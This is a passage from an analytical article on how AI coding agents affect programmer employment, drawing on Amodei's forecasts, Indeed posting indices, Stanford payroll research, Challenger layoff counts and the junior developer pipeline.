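In the last column, total labor is highest when people do a tenth of the original work, and it falls as they do less. AI could therefore create programming jobs for years and later destroy them, even if customers respond to prices the same way throughout. Once people do none of the original work (a = 0), total labor is zero at any elasticity.

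Amodei's remarks in Davos point to this limit, since he didn't expect the models to stop at 90 percent of the work.

### Amodei's forecasts about programmers

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That period ended in September 2025, and he was wrong for the industry as a whole. Fortune reported four months later that AI was writing only about 20 to 40 percent of the code at most companies other than Anthropic.

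Amodei was closer to the truth about his own company. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in February 2026 that he hadn't edited a line of code by hand since November (Munis, 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*). Even Cherny, who must be one of the tool's most committed users, reached that point about two months after Amodei's deadline.

In January 2026, also in Davos, Amodei told The Economist that models could do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do within six to twelve months (Small, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*). This claim is much bolder because it covers the whole job. The six-month mark passed in July, and the twelve-month mark comes in January 2027. Amodei wasn't completely sure about the speed, and said AI couldn't yet automate chip manufacturing or the training of models.

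Models now look very unlikely to be able to do all of a software engineer's work by January. At OpenAI in October, agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a researcher two to eight hours. Researchers aren't typical engineers, but it would be surprising if ordinary engineering were almost fully automated while agents failed that often. Whether models will be able to do most of an engineer's work is harder to judge. Agents do better on short tasks, so they might manage most of an engineer's tasks before they can do the work that takes up most of an engineer's time. The forecast was about what models can do, so even if it comes true, a company could keep its engineers for a while.

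Amodei was more hopeful on 5 May, when he shared a stage with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase. Lichtenberg reports him saying that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the other 10 percent expands to fill people's time and makes them ten times as productive. In the formula, e = 1 when the same number of people make ten times as much software. If customers wanted only five times as much, half of the programmers would have nothing to do.

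He added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption". Speed can matter a great deal even if demand eventually catches up. Suppose programmers become ten times as productive over three years, while demand for software takes ten years to grow tenfold. If both grow at a steady rate, demand will only have doubled after three years, and companies will need 20 percent of the original labor. All of the work would come back over the next seven years, but by then many programmers would have found other careers.

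Amodei's May statement can't be judged right or wrong, because it allows for both full employment and disruption. His remark to Tucker about vanishing careers can't be judged either, because it had no date. On 5 May he told the audience that companies could use AI to do the same work with fewer resources or more work with the same resources, and that the second option "requires creativity".

Cherny said in February that the title "software engineer" would start to go away by the end of the year and that "builder" would replace it. International Business Times reports that the job-tracking firm Extern counted roughly 174,000 live postings for a "software engineer" in October, up from about 139,000 in July. With less than a month of the year left, employers seem to be using the title more.

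### Employment and job postings

No government agency counts how many programmers have lost their jobs to AI. The United States had fewer software developers in January 2024 than in January 2018, according to ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP. Coding agents can't have caused that decline, because hardly anyone used them at the time.

Technology workers in the United States still have a lower unemployment rate than workers overall, at 3.5 percent compared with 4.3 percent in April 2026, according to the trade association CompTIA's analysis of official data, reported by Channel Dive. The technology figure includes support and security staff as well as developers. By November the overall rate had fallen to 4 percent, although the country lost 6,000 jobs that month, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026).

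Job postings show more of what has happened since coding agents became good. The job site Indeed publishes an index of American postings for software developers, set to 100 in February 2020. The figure for May 2026 comes from FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026), and the others come from International Business Times:

| Date | Index of software postings |
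|---|---|
| Peak in 2022 | 233.8 |
| Low in May 2025 | 61.1 |
| 1 May 2026 | 72.1 |
| October 2026 | 78.1 |

Software job postings on Indeed in October were 28 percent above their low but only a third of their peak. Indeed's research group, Hiring Lab, notes that software postings rose by almost 15 percent after Claude Code appeared in February 2025, while postings for all jobs fell by 7 percent. It also found that the occupations most exposed to AI lost the most postings between 2022 and 2026 but have generally recovered the most over the past year.

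Indeed's chief economist, Svenja Gudell, takes this as a sign that the most exposed workers could benefit from AI, according to Fortune (2026). The figures are evidence against the idea that coding agents have already made developers unnecessary, but they are weaker evidence that agents created the new demand. Postings had fallen by almost three-quarters from their peak, so some recovery was likely even without agents, and it would tend to be largest in the occupations where postings had fallen furthest.

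Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, which Indeed Hiring Lab interprets as growing demand for experienced people. But senior roles also made up 69.3 percent of all software postings in early 2026 (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). If both figures use the same definition of "senior", the senior share of postings hardly changed during the recovery. Software was already hard for beginners to enter, and the recovery has done little to change that.

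The recovery isn't worldwide either. Software's share of all postings is still shrinking in Germany. In India, software postings fell 12.3 percent in three months, according to People Matters' *Software job postings fall 12.3% as AI reshapes tech hiring in India*. Indian companies write a lot of code for foreign clients, who may now be giving some of that work to AI agents, but Indeed's data don't show what caused the decline.

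### Workers aged 22 to 25

Employers don't fill every job they advertise, and AI may be making postings less reliable. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them. Their own Stanford University study uses ADP's payroll records, which show who has a job. It follows 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month at the same set of companies from January 2021 to June 2026.

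The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or assist with. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it rose by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The first version of the study used data for July 2025, when the shortfall was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap.

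The 19 percent figure covers all exposed occupations, including customer service. Employment of early-career software developers fell 20 percent, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in UA.News' *US developer job openings rise nearly 15% despite AI*. UA.News dates the fall from the spread of generative AI, but International Business Times dates it from 2024, which would mean employment fell considerably faster.

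Companies have mostly been hiring fewer of these young workers, not firing them. Hiring slowed more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, while the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the codified knowledge people learn from textbooks and makes the tacit knowledge they gain from experience more valuable. In support of this, they found that young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, but not in the same way where people mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves.

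The study is less clear about whether AI caused the decline. In a version of the data that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The researchers then allowed for other differences between occupations:

| What the comparison allows for | Gap for workers aged 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
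| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Working from home | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Controlling for education halves the gap, and the remainder is uncertain enough that it could be zero. Perhaps something other than AI has made companies hire fewer graduates. But graduates also do much of the work that language models are good at, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's effect. The gap is also smaller in national surveys, and occupations exposed to AI had already followed a different path during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured what AI caused.

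Other economists are more optimistic. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management has repeatedly argued that AI will increase the demand for labor, which he calls the "Jevons employment effect". The Stanford researchers don't disagree with the optimists about total employment so far. They found no widespread job losses, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent across the whole sample. Workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of that sample, so they can do badly without much effect on the total. The researchers' title compares these young workers to the canaries that miners took underground because gas affected the birds first. The comparison suggests that other workers could be affected later, whereas Slok expects demand for labor to grow.

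### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce. According to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, technology companies announced 178,450 cuts through November 2026, 16 percent more than in the same period of 2025. Announced cuts in all industries fell by 41 percent, to 692,510.

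Employers cited AI for 142,393 of the cuts, or about 21 percent, and economic conditions for 155,638, according to the German article *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). In all of 2025, they cited AI for 54,836. These figures are for planned cuts in every occupation, and some of the plans take years to carry out. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

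The monthly figures fluctuate much more than AI's abilities do. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few large companies' announcements probably account for most of these swings.

Companies also have reasons to blame AI for job cuts it didn't cause. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that it hired too many people or lost customers. In CBS News' *Layoffs jumped in January as companies pull back on hiring* (2026), economists suggest that AI may be a pretext for some of the cuts. But companies can cut jobs because of AI without mentioning it, particularly by not replacing people who leave, and Challenger's figures would miss those cuts.

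### Overhiring, interest rates and data centers

Software companies had plenty of reasons to employ fewer people before agents could code. In 2022, software was the only field in which hiring more than doubled, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?*, which uses Indeed's vacancy data. A company that grew from 100 developers to 200 during the boom and later found it needed only 130 would cut 70 jobs even without AI, and it would hire few graduates in the meantime. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) cites both overhiring and the rush into AI as causes of the industry's job losses.

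Rising interest rates also contributed to the slump. When rates were low, investors were willing to fund software companies that might not make a profit for years. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and software job postings peaked that year, before ChatGPT was released. Rates explain the start of the slump better than they explain what has happened to young workers since. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found kept widening long after rates peaked, and accounting for rates barely changed it. A general slowdown in hiring is a more serious alternative explanation, because it hurts people looking for a first job more than those who already have one. But the researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where people usually start work younger.

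Programmers can also lose their jobs because of spending on AI, even if AI does none of their work. A company that cuts 500 developers who cost $200,000 each frees $100 million a year, which it can spend on chips and data centers. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks job cuts, said in April that AI was taking "the money for those roles" whether or not it was replacing the jobs. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are all building data centers on a huge scale. People Matters lists about 30,000 job cuts at Amazon between October 2025 and January 2026, 8,000 at Meta in April, and voluntary retirement offers at Microsoft that affected about 8,750 people.

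Layoffs of this kind are weak evidence for or against Amodei's argument that AI will take over the work. Companies that are only short of money might rehire when they finish building, but they won't if agents can do the work.

### Specifying, reviewing and operating

Programmers who keep their jobs are spending less time writing code. UA.News reports that one in three pull requests (proposals to change a shared program) on GitHub now involves an AI agent, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier. Someone still has to tell the agent what to change, check the result and deal with problems that arise once customers use it. Sneha Puri, an economist at Indeed Hiring Lab, says companies want developers who can oversee AI's output, improve products and help clients fit the new tools into their daily work.

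Ford thinks the bottleneck has moved from building software to finding out whether it is right. If a programmer can carefully review 300 lines of code an hour, a full day's reading covers about 2,400 lines, which an agent can write in minutes. To keep up, the programmer can read less carefully, have other agents do some of the checking, or ask for less code. Cherny told an interviewer in February that he still checked what Claude wrote because so many people use the program.

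Cherny enjoys the new arrangement because it leaves him more time to talk to users and work out what to build. He compares programmers to scribes, who after the invention of printing could spend less time copying books and more on binding and illustration. But hardly anyone now makes a living by copying books, so the comparison is less reassuring than he intends.

The share of engineers who specialize in the front end, the part of a program that users see, fell by about 25 percent between early 2022 and early 2026, according to SignalFire's report. AI has made it easier for engineers who work on the rest of the program to build the front end themselves.

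Some of Ford's clients are also now asking whether they would rather have a team of ten programmers or a team of nine with a large token budget. If a programmer costs $200,000 a year, dropping one gives each of the other nine about $22,000 a year for tokens, or $89 per working day. That buys eight or nine agent sessions a day at the price per session Carlini paid to build his compiler. The smaller team produces more than the team of ten if those sessions make each programmer just over 11 percent more productive.

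### Where senior programmers will come from

At large technology companies, hiring of engineers has fallen by 11 percent since 2019, but hiring of new graduates for all roles has fallen by 65 percent, according to SignalFire. Senior developers start out as juniors, so such a large cut could eventually leave companies short of the experienced developers they most want.

The shortage would take a long time to appear. Suppose an industry needs 1,000 senior developers and 40 of them retire each year. If juniors take eight years to become senior and half of them drop out first, companies have to hire 80 juniors a year to replace the retirees. Now suppose they hire only 28, a cut of 65 percent. For eight years the industry still has 1,000 seniors, because the juniors hired earlier keep moving up. After that, only 14 new seniors arrive each year to replace the 40 who retire, and ten years later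 the industry has 740 seniors.

Each company also has a reason to let others train juniors. Juniors used to earn part of their pay by doing simple work, such as fixing a misaligned button, while they learned. An agent can now do much of that work for a few dollars, so a company that hires juniors is paying mostly for what they will be able to do later. If it spends $60,000 training someone, a competitor can hire that person away with a $20,000 raise.

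The shortage of senior developers won't be a problem if agents can do their work by the time it arrives. A company that stops hiring juniors today is in effect betting that they will. Amodei's forecasts imply that agents will be able to do this work years before then, but if he is wrong, the lost training would take most of a decade to replace.

Ford sees three possible futures for junior developers. The profession could copy medicine, which built training hospitals even though experienced doctors are more valuable than new ones. It could end up like the nuclear industry, which stopped building plants, lost the people who knew how, and now faces shortages and delays as it tries to restart. Or companies could keep juniors because they are useful in a team. Ford favors practices such as mobbing, in which several developers work on the same code together, because he has often seen first-year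 colleagues notice things that everyone else missed. Juniors are less likely to do this if each developer works alone with an agent.

Some graduates are starting companies instead of waiting to be hired. SignalFire found that graduates of the 20 best American computer science programs were twice as likely to be founders in 2025 as in 2022. Coding agents make a first product cheaper to build, but these founders will have to find customers and learn without a senior colleague to point out their mistakes.
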